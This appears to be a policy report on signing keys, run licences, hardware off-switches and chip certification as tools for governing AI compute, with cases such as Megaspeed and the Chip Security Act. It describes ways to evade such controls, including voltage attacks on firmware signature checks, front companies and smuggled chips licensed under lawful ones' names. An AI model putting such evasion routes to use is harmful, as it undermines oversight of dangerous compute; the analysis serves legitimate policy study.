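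### Nvidia's stolen signing keys

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The data it leaked included two of the company's code-signing certificates with their private keys, which Nvidia had used to sign software such as drivers. Within days other people were using them to sign malware. (These were not the device keys or the attestation keys of Nvidia's GPUs.)

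Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them. To support older hardware, Microsoft exempts drivers from its newer signing rules if their certificate was issued before 29 July 2015. Blocking everything signed with the stolen keys would also have blocked genuine old Nvidia drivers. Administrators could protect their machines with a policy limiting which Nvidia drivers Windows could load, but this took more work than an ordinary update.

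A short certificate lifetime therefore gives no protection if verifiers ignore the expiry date. Verifiers could have kept timestamped drivers working and rejected the new malware by accepting an expired certificate's signature only if a trusted timestamp showed it was made before the expiry date.

Nvidia could also have destroyed the private keys when their certificates expired, because checking old signatures requires only the public keys. IANA plans to do this with the outgoing DNS root key on 29 April 2027.

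### Revocation lists and short-lived certificates

If a key below the root is stolen, a CA can revoke its certificate or, if the certificate is short-lived, let it expire. The table assumes a revocation list published weekly and a certificate that lasts seven days.

| Method | How long a stolen key can remain useful after discovery | What happens if an attacker blocks the connection |
|---|---|---|
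| Revocation list | Up to a week | The verifier uses its last list until that expires |
| Online query | Minutes, if the verifier asks every time | A fail-open verifier accepts the certificate, a fail-closed one rejects it |
| Short-lived certificate | Up to a week | The certificate still expires |

Online queries worked poorly in web browsers, although they look best in the table. Most browsers treated a missing answer as "not revoked", because otherwise a breakdown at a CA would have made all its customers' websites unreachable. An attacker who can impersonate a website to its visitors can often also block the query, so the check failed in the situation it was meant for. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, ended its query service in August 2025 and now also offers certificates that last about six days. The industry's rules no longer require revocation information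 for certificates valid for seven days or less.

A chip registry could issue weekly certificates for a million chips from one server, which would need to produce fewer than two signatures per second on average. The registry would have to be reliable, because a breakdown of more than a week would leave every chip without a valid certificate. An air-gapped cluster would need a courier to bring new certificates every week, so it would probably get longer-lasting certificates and accept revocation lists that staff carried in.

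Short lifetimes also give the issuer more power, since it can cut off a holder by not renewing a certificate. This leaves no entry on a revocation list, so outsiders may find it hard to tell a deliberate refusal from a technical fault. If chips were designed to work only with a current certificate, that certificate would in effect be a licence to run them.

### The timetable for quantum-resistant signatures

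Sometimes an entire signature scheme needs replacing, along with every key that uses it. A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones for RSA and the elliptic-curve schemes, such as ECDSA, that protect most certificates today. No such computer is known to exist. In August 2024, the US standards institute, NIST, published standards for two quantum-resistant signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Official dates for switching to them still differ by years.

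| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) requires resistant algorithms in most new equipment for national security systems |
| 2030 | The NSA requires them for all signatures on software and firmware in those systems |
| After 2030 | NIST's draft plan of November 2024 discourages RSA and elliptic-curve signatures at the lowest strength still allowed (112 bits), such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys |
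| After 2035 | The same plan forbids them at any strength |

The DNS root will first move from RSA to ECDSA, which is not resistant to quantum attacks either. ICANN intends to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and phase out RSA in 2029, Domain Brief reports. Hackaday incorrectly describes this change as quantum-safe. ICANN received 12 comments on the plan, ranging from broad support to technical objections, according to its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

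Size is one obstacle to using quantum-resistant signatures in the DNS. A typical ECDSA signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA needs 2,420. Huston puts the limit for an answer that travels safely in one packet at about 1,210 bytes. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* reports that Cloudflare's public resolver began checking quantum-resistant signatures in September 2026, but full protection requires support at every level up to the root, and that support is not yet in general use.

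Chips and weights have room for larger signatures, since a few thousand bytes add little next to a 140-gigabyte model, but how long they last is a problem. Huston argues that most DNS keys can wait because they are in use for only months or a year or two, except for the root key, which has stayed in use for about eight years at a time. AI chips may be used for that long. If the permanent startup code of a chip sold in 2026 can check only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, no update can add another scheme, and anyone who could break the old one could sign firmware for the chip. The second generation of the open-source Caliptra design adds ML-DSA, but this helps only chips that have yet to be built.

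Signed weights are easier to protect. SHA-256 should remain secure, because the best known quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps to find a file that matches a given hash. If Example Lab gets a quantum-resistant timestamp for its 2026 signature before anyone can break the original signature scheme, the hospital can still rely on the signature. The lab does not have to change the weights or sign them again.

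## Signed permission to run, and who holds the signing keys

A run licence is a signed, expiring message that a chip needs to run, or to run at full speed. The chip checks for the licence itself, so the requirement applies even in a private data centre that no inspector knows about. By contrast, revoking the certificate that names a chip's holder does not stop the chip, so a registry depends on relying parties, those who check certificates, to act on the revocation.

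A chip that needs a run licence stops when the licence expires, without anyone sending it an order. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop signal. An owner who blocks a licence only disables their own chip. A licence can also cover only certain actions, such as a very large training run by a developer that has passed an audit.

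### The exchange between chip and authoriser

Ansari credits the most detailed design to Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block controls something the chip can't do without, such as part of its addition logic or a switch that routes data. The exchange works like this:

1. When the chip starts, each block has a usage allowance of zero and withholds its operation.
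2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser, the party that decides who may use the chip.
3. If the authoriser agrees, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block verifies the licence with the authoriser's public key, which is part of the circuit, and confirms that the licence is for the nonce it has just generated.
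5. If so, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and starts to work.
6. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero the block stops, and the chip's results are faulty until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. If a million chips with a thousand blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 3.65 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 10^-26. (Petrie gives 10^-25, but his multiplication is off by a factor of ten.)

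A licence in this design permits a certain amount of computation rather than a period of use, so an owner could leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later. However, the allowance returns to zero at every restart, so after a power cut a data centre would need new licences before any of its chips could work again.

Petrie uses many blocks so that an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The blocks contain only a public key, so there is no secret to extract.

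Petrie would also include blocks of other designs, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some with no cryptography, in case one type fails. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits, the authoriser would keep a copy, and each licence would consist of the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 monthly licences, the owner would have seen at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2^25 combinations at one guess per second would take about a year.

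The built-in public key is also a weakness, because nobody can replace it. Anyone who stole the matching private key could license every chip with that public key for as long as the chips last. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign.

### What exists and what is only designed

Petrie's off-switch exists only as a design. He estimated its size from published circuits and reports no test of a finished block. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

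Firmware might bring licences to existing chips sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a firmware update that would make a chip require a licence containing the chip's identity, an expiry date and the signature of a regulator or treaty partner. But firmware is easier to defeat than thousands of circuits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at the moment it checks the firmware's signature. On an unprotected chip, this can make the check wrongly succeed, allowing the attacker to load firmware that doesn't require a licence.

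The closest commercial product to a run licence is Intel On Demand, in which a licence unlocks extra features of a processor. Ansari notes that it resembles a proposal for GPUs that would drop to 1% of their performance when a licence expired. Intel's product shows that processors can check licences, but it only has to stop customers from avoiding a fee. A run licence would have to withstand attacks by smugglers with laboratories, and perhaps by governments.

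| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Device keys and signed firmware on AI chips | In use |
| Licences for extra processor features | Commercial product |
| Run licences through firmware on existing AI chips | Proposal |
| Off-switch circuits throughout the chip | Paper design |
| FlexHEG | Designs, and a prototype that measures power use |
| Joint approval of a training run by several governments | Concept without a prototype |

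*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes joint approval, in which the chips for a large training run would start work only after every party has signed for that run. Ansari rates this as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when one party doesn't respond.

### How flexHEG devices would accept new rules

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would attach a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. The processor would check the chip's activity against rules in its firmware, which might forbid training a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) predicted that a concentrated effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.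 The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use, which is useful for monitoring but is far from the whole system.

Anyone who can change a device's firmware can change the rules it enforces, so Petrie and Aarne propose that each device store a list of *n* public keys and accept an update only if it has *k* valid signatures.

1. It hashes the new firmware.
2. It goes through the signatures and ignores any from a signer who is not on the list or whose signature it has already counted.
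3. It verifies each remaining signature against the hash.
4. It accepts the update as soon as *k* different signers have passed.

Ignoring repeats is essential, because otherwise one signer could send the same signature *k* times.

An update may also change the list of signers or the threshold, so any *k* holders who agreed once could remove the others and take permanent control. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for system-wide changes than for small adjustments, and changes to the list would need the highest threshold.

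Owners might avoid a stricter rule by not installing the firmware that contains it. Each run licence could therefore specify the oldest firmware version it permits, and a device with older firmware would stop. An owner could then delay a new rule only until the current licence ran out, which would be up to three months with three-month licences. Daily licences would shorten the delay but would be a burden for an air-gapped site. For such sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way network links, which can bring licences in without letting data out.

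*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines who should sign if the signers are states. It first considers a small group of major powers, each with a veto over new rules. Every version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, so a single state could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Allowing a majority to extend the existing rules would remove that threat.

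Extensions also create a loophole. A state could agree to a stricter rule but secretly sign an extension of the old one and keep using the old rule in some of its data centres, where the devices could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a few states to withhold their signatures until the others meet their demands.

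Another safeguard is a minimum set of permissions that nobody can withdraw, such as permission to run any computation on a small enough cluster. Devices would fall back on these permissions when their rules expired. This would protect small users from censorship and make a deadlock between states less damaging. But if the fallback had a security flaw, nobody could force owners to repair it.

### Five signatures out of seven

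If five of seven key holders must sign, two refusals leave five willing signers, so it takes three to block. In general, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block a decision. (*International Security Applications* gives *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

Assume that thieves obtain each key with a probability of 5% during some period, independently of the others. They need at least five keys:

P(misuse) = Σ C(7, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(7−*i*), for *i* = 5 to 7

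Here C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of seven. The result is about 6 in a million. If each key instead has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable, the same sum from *i* = 3 to 7 gives about a 0.4% chance of a block.

| Signatures required | Chance of misuse | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 7 | 30% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
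| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 7 of 7 | Less than 1 in a billion | 30% |

Requiring five of seven key holders to sign suits a system where misuse would be much worse than a delay. But these figures depend on the key holders being independent, and real key holders share many things.

Suppose five of the seven keys are stored in hardware security modules of the same model, and there is a 1% chance that thieves find a flaw that exposes all five. The chance of misuse is then at least 1%, more than 1,600 times the earlier figure. If three keys are in one building, and there is a 1% chance that a fire or power failure makes all three unavailable, the chance of a block rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%.

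Governments are harder to model with the formula because they choose when to act. A government with three key holders in its jurisdiction may be able to order them to refuse to sign, and one with five could authorise whatever it liked. It would probably give the order to refuse when control of the chips mattered most.

No single vendor, building or government should account for more than two of the seven keys, so that none can block a decision alone. This requires at least four of each. Two allied governments with two keys each could still block decisions together. And if all seven key holders rely on one engineering team's summary of an update, they may all sign the same malicious file.

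### The DNS root key ceremonies

The DNS root key has been under shared custody since 2010. It is stored in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. People normally meet four times a year to use it, following a script while outsiders watch online. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) depicts one of these meetings in El Segundo, the Californian site.

In the original arrangement, each site had seven volunteers from the Internet community in various countries, and three of them had to help activate the module. Seven other volunteers held shares of a key that protected the backups, and any five of them could restore that key together. Each ceremony produced signatures for about three months, so a short delay did no harm.

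Several holders can become unavailable at once even if nobody has lost a key. In 2020, pandemic travel restrictions kept volunteers in different countries at home. Some mailed ICANN the keys to their deposit boxes, and its staff held the ceremony without them and signed nine months' worth of material. The system kept working because the organisers could relax the separation between holders, but a hostile insider might have exploited that same ability.

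The ceremonies are a weaker precedent for sharing control between rival states. Both sites are in the United States, and the volunteers' smartcards stay in safes there, so one government could seize everything needed to use the key. Resolver operators could respond by installing another root key, but the owner of a chip with a built-in licence key could not replace that key.

Run licences would also need far more signatures. Each of Petrie's blocks needs a signature on a fresh nonce, so nobody can prepare licences in advance. If a million chips had a thousand blocks each, and each block needed two licences a day, servers would have to produce about 23,000 signatures per second automatically.

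A ceremony could still approve firmware updates. It could also certify the servers' keys for three months at a time, if the blocks could check a short certificate chain. An intruder on the servers could then license any chip until that certificate expired. Alternatively, each of the seven holders could run a server that contributed to every licence, but this would put all seven keys online, where thieves could reach them more easily.

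### Why the holder of the licence key governs

A licence key can look like a technical detail of a policy that a legislature has already decided. The argument that its holder is the real governing authority goes as follows:

1. The chips work only with a current licence.
2. Only the holder of the key can issue one.
3. Owners have no affordable way around the check and no equally good chips without it.
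4. So nobody can keep using the chips without the holder's continuing consent.
5. Whoever can withhold consent can attach conditions to it.

The key holder can therefore both set and enforce rules for the chips, whatever its official role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists possible conditions for renewal, including that chips report their activity or location. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, point out that a signed compute licence both records a decision and enforces it. Unlike a court, which needs someone to collect the fines it imposes, an authoriser that refuses to renew a licence only has to wait for the current one to expire.

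Authority lies with whoever can reliably determine what the key signs, and that may not be the key's holder. For example, a chip maker might run the licence servers while the US Commerce Department decided who got a licence. The department would then have the authority, but only as long as it could make the chip maker obey. If a licence needs signatures from five of seven keyholders, any five can grant it and any three can block it. An owner abroad may have no court that can order any of them to sign.

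Chandra and colleagues would let the people an AI agent affects decide whether it gets computing time. Supporters and opponents would contribute a special currency, and each side's weight would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who gave 4 each would have a weight of 100, while one opponent who gave 36 would have a weight of 36. The agent would get its computing time even though the supporters had contributed only 20 in total. But the chip would check only the signature on the licence, not whether the vote took place, so the people running the vote would also have to control the signing key.

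The easiest premise to dispute is that owners have no alternative. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Until then, the key holder would control only some of the relevant chips, and manufacturers outside the scheme could keep making others.

### What licences could achieve

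Licences could remove the reason to smuggle chips. If 4,096 chips disappeared on the way to a buyer, the authoriser could stop signing licences for them, and whoever had them would be unable to use them. The same method would help with a treaty if a state claimed to have lost some chips and then used them in secret. *International Security Applications* suggests that the other parties could regain confidence by denying licences to the missing chips.

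Rules could also change after the sale. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can design biological weapons. Without licences, governments would have to find every owner of suitable chips and persuade or force them to stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that each allow a fixed amount of computation, so that refusing to renew them would act as a "pause button".

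Smugglers could still try to get licences through a front company. The random nonces in Petrie's main design don't identify the chip that generated them. A registered buyer could leave 1,000 lawful chips switched off and request licences in their name for 1,000 smuggled ones. The authoriser would still limit how many chips ran at once, but not which ones or where. Closing this gap would also require each chip to sign its nonces with its device key and pass a location check.

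### Coercion and outages

A government that controlled the key could let another country's licences lapse during a trade dispute. RPKI authorities have a similar power over Internet addresses, but a lapsed run licence would stop the hardware. Ansari considers this risk the main objection to remote disabling, because many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage.

*International Security Applications* describes a remedy in which a chip could run with a licence from any one of several major states, and would stop only if all of them refused. This is the one-of-seven rule in the table. It makes coercion very difficult, but one stolen key or one lenient government could keep every smuggled chip running.

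Dividing the signing keys between two rival states would not solve the problem of who should control them. If the United States could stop chips in China by refusing to sign, Chinese buyers would depend on Washington. Without that veto, Beijing could license smuggled chips. Including other countries would help only if both sides trusted them to decide.

A chip stops working when its licence runs out, so a breakdown of the licence service would eventually stop lawful users' chips too. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. If every copy of the signing key were lost, the chips that depended on it would never work again. Keeping copies in several countries prevents that, but gives thieves more places to steal one from. A design fault in the security blocks could also stop lawful work, and a firmware update could not repair the circuit.

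### The dispute over kill switches

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with US export rules. The US had just lifted its restrictions on the chip, PC Gamer reported. The Chinese agency claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. It demanded documents on the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*.

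Nvidia denied the claim. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against building such a control in future. He wrote that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would exploit, and damages trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

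Supporters of licences can answer some of these objections well. The objection to secret backdoors doesn't apply to a published mechanism that buyers know about before they pay. Threshold signing and separate keys for each batch would reduce the danger from a single theft, although much of that danger could return if the keys are held on shared equipment or under the same government.

The Clipper Chip is also an imperfect comparison, because it gave the government access to private communications, whereas a run licence only permits or prevents computation. But Petrie acknowledges that the exchange requires the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. Operators of air-gapped data centres may worry that someone could hide stolen data in the nonces, which are supposed to look random.

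The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because the phone's owner controls them. A run licence that the owner could switch off would not stop a smuggler, so supporters of run licences have to defend outside control over hardware someone else has bought. Their case depends on how dangerous they think unlicensed use of the chips would be.

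The H20 episode also shows how easily a foreign government can become suspicious. Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, since outsiders have no easy way to rule out a hidden key in an advanced chip. An openly declared licence would confirm that Nvidia had the power the Chinese agency accused it of hiding. Buyers who feared that power could switch to other makers' chips, and licences would then govern less of the market. Nvidia has little left to lose in China, where its sales to data centres are close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, but its customers in other countries might raise the same concerns.

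### Representative Foster's licensing bill

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, wants to make licences compulsory. In 2025 he was planning a bill to stop chips from starting without the proper export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In November 2026 he announced that he would introduce a licensing bill in 2027. Infobae reported that it would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. The bill would go further than the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, because that act would reveal where chips are but not disable them.

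Foster's party won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The majorities improve the bill's chances of a hearing, but President Trump could veto it, and an override would need Republican votes in both chambers.

The announcement leaves open who would sign the licences and how often a chip would have to renew them. If a chip needed a licence only once, a buyer could activate it lawfully and then sell it to a smuggler. Regular renewal would close that gap but give the signer continuing power over every lawful owner. Congress would have to decide whether the Commerce Department, the manufacturer or a group of key holders should have that power, and what an owner could do if wrongly refused a licence.

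## What certification can and cannot do for AI governance

Certificates that only record who controls a chip are easier to defend than run licences, because they cannot stop a lawful owner's hardware. The argument that they would help to govern AI has five premises:

1. Dangerous AI development needs many advanced chips.
2. A scheme can certify most of these chips.
3. The certificates name the parties that really control the chips.
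4. Authorities can find uncertified chips or make them less useful.
5. Governments can hold a named controller to rules.

If all five are true, nobody can develop dangerous AI on a large scale without a government knowing whom to hold responsible. In its strongest form, the argument allows the scheme to miss some chips, as long as hiding enough of them for a dangerous project is slow, expensive and risky.

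### How many chips a dangerous project needs

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If it reaches 40% of that speed in practice, it performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, would then take about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which would take about 3,200 H100s over the same period.

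Clusters of this size are hard to hide, but the number of chips needed falls as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the necessary computation every year, about 1,000 H100s could do the larger run after five years. Ansari also lists four ways for developers to gain capability without crossing a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its first training run, and using more computation when the model answers questions.

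Supporters of certification can reply that the largest developers benefit from the same improvements, so the most capable models will probably still come from the largest clusters. This is a good reply if the main danger comes from models that are ahead of everyone's defences, but it is weak if a fixed level of ability is dangerous, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a pandemic virus, because a small cluster will eventually be able to reach that level.

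Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary Internet speeds. Spreading the run doesn't reduce the number of chips they need, so a register would still count them, but each site can be small enough to go unnoticed.

The first premise fails completely for models whose weights someone has published or leaked. A model with 70 billion weights fits into the memory of two H100s, so certifying large clusters would do nothing to stop people from running it. Certifying chips can at best slow the development of new models. Signatures on the original files don't restrict copies. A January 2025 rule placed a US export control on the weights of advanced models, but the United States never enforced the rule and removed the control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's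 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Chips that the scheme would miss

Owners of chips already in use could register them late, but they can prove a chip's identity only if it has a device key. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from before the Hopper generation lack the attestation this requires. Owners who had bought from a smuggler would also have a strong reason not to register.

Chips sold before the scheme began will make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. If that power doubled every year, they would provide only an eighth of it after three years, even if none had failed. But each working chip would be as powerful as before, and 32,000 old H100s could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A regulator who worries about the most advanced models can therefore mostly wait for old chips to become irrelevant, but one who worries about a fixed level of ability has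 to wait until they wear out.

Chips from makers outside the scheme are a more lasting problem. As of 2023, TSMC, Samsung and Intel made most of the world's advanced chips, so a scheme with a few participants could cover nearly all new ones. That concentration may not last. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found in 2025 data that Chinese makers of chip-making equipment were still gaining market share, although lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, remained one of their weakest fields. Ansari warns that developing and spreading the mechanisms a treaty would need may take about as long as the concentration lasts.

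A scheme imposed by one country may also push buyers towards these other makers. The version of the Chip Security Act before the House of Representatives in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), takes this risk into account. It would have the Commerce Department assess every year how competitive foreign chips are, and would let the department waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The second premise is therefore plausible for new chips from the leading makers today, but it would stay true only if a government kept other countries in the scheme.

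### Front companies and remote tenants

Smugglers have often used other companies' names. In one American case, three people allegedly named companies in Thailand as the buyers when they tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million. According to the criminal complaint reported by The Daily Signal, 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China.

Signed credentials for company officers, such as the vLEI, would have helped if the smugglers used the Thai companies' names without permission, because no officer of those companies would have signed the order. If the companies agreed to act as fronts, their officers would have signed, and the seller would have had a valid signature from a company that was not the real buyer. To learn more, the seller would have had to ask who owned the companies, who paid them and where the servers were going.

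Remote tenants are harder to deal with because the certificate can be entirely correct. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared to be free to rent them, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. A register would have correctly listed the data centres there as the chips' holders.

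### The rule on remote access

The US government now restricts the tenants as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives certain companies a large amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a group of 22 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

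The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of a chip's power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to roughly 750 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule applies well below the scale of leading training runs. The rule adds up the computing power a company receives from "linked" data centres that share work, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a job.

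The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Services that only rank or recommend content, such as those for online shops, are exempt.

To comply, exporters have to know who controls their customers' customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, exporters must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule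 more strictly and concludes that in that case the exporter is presumed to know of a violation.

The rule does not require cryptographic certificates, but they could work well for identifying a tenant's ultimate parent. The tenant could present a signed statement naming its parent, and every data centre could check it in the same way. The statement would not show whether the tenant resells its capacity. The rule also covers indirect access through an intermediary, so the data centre would have to detect resale by other means.

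The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a Remote Access Security Act that would have given it authority over such services. Congress has not passed that act, and WilmerHale questions whether the bureau can impose every part of the rule without it. According to the *Toaster* article, the bureau maintains that the 2023 rule has always covered remote access.

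### Megaspeed as a test case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows what an accurate certificate could have added. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible chip diversion. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead, and the investigation is now criminal.

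The two departments confirmed the investigation in a joint statement in November 2026. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the statement announces no criminal charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, and it mentions 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations. Singapore's police opened a separate investigation in December 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Everything below about diversion is therefore an allegation.

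Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays an October 2025 New York Times report, which alleged that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and either let Chinese companies use them or re-exported them to China. A certificate's value depends on which of the two happened, if either did.

If Megaspeed moved chips to China, a certificate naming it as their holder would have stayed accurate, because moving a chip doesn't change who owns it. A location check could have revealed the move, or at least shown that some chips had stopped responding. The certificates would have given inspectors a list of chips to look for during their June 2025 visit, and officials could have challenged each chip instead of counting boxes.

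If the chips stayed in South-East Asia and Chinese companies rented them, neither the certificate nor the location check would have raised an alarm. Investigators would have needed Megaspeed's customer records and a clear rule against the rentals, and the United States did not spell out such a rule until November 2026.

In the Megaspeed case, a certificate could have helped most by identifying a subsidiary's parent company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If every buyer had to present a credential naming its parent company, a distributor's software could have blocked the subsidiary's orders automatically. This would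 have helped only if the sellers did not know about the connection. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department permitted it to ship to Megaspeed, and if so, Nvidia would have learned nothing new from a certificate.

The sources also differ on who controls Megaspeed. Shilov traces it to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, set up in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. UA.News relays a Financial Times report that subsidiaries of the Chinese company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money in 2024 and that Alibaba is its largest customer. These statements could all be true. A certificate listing shareholders would then show no Chinese control, even though a lender that is also the largest customer might have considerable influence. For the third premise to hold in a case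 like this, the registry would have to record loans and major customers as well as owners, and somebody would have to check those records.

### Finding uncertified chips

Smugglers can easily disguise a chip. According to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, the accused in the $160 million case of December 2025 allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on H100 and H200 chips with labels for a fictional brand, "Sandkyan". Anyone who powered up the chips and challenged their device keys would have found genuine Nvidia hardware, but customs officers would first have had to suspect a shipment of unknown chips.

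Authorities can look for whole data centres instead of single chips. Ansari describes infrared images that show the heat from undeclared sites, electricity readings that suggest large clusters, and customs statistics that reveal unusual trade through third countries. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

Ansari notes that no published study measures how often power readings falsely suggest AI training. The false-alarm rate matters because hidden clusters are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 sites with high electricity use, ten of which hide an AI cluster. A test that detects nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the other sites would flag about 109 in total, and only about one in twelve of those would have a cluster. Inspectors could visit 109 sites in a year, so even this crude test would be useful.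 With a false-alarm rate of 10%, they would have about 1,000 sites to visit.

Making uncertified chips less useful is harder than finding them, because a private data centre can run them without updates from the chipmaker or hosting from a cloud company. Some proposals would limit how fast chips can exchange data with chips outside an approved group. Ansari rates chips with such limits as speculative, and advances in distributed training are making the limits less effective. The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on detection, which is the focus of the main American bill.

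### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. House members introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

Huizenga's amendment of 28 June 2026, the version offered for the annual defence bill, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips that enables "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Such mechanisms include regular audits at the buyer's site, statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and "ping-based" location checks, which rely on signal delay. A company could therefore comply without any cryptographic proof if the department allowed it.

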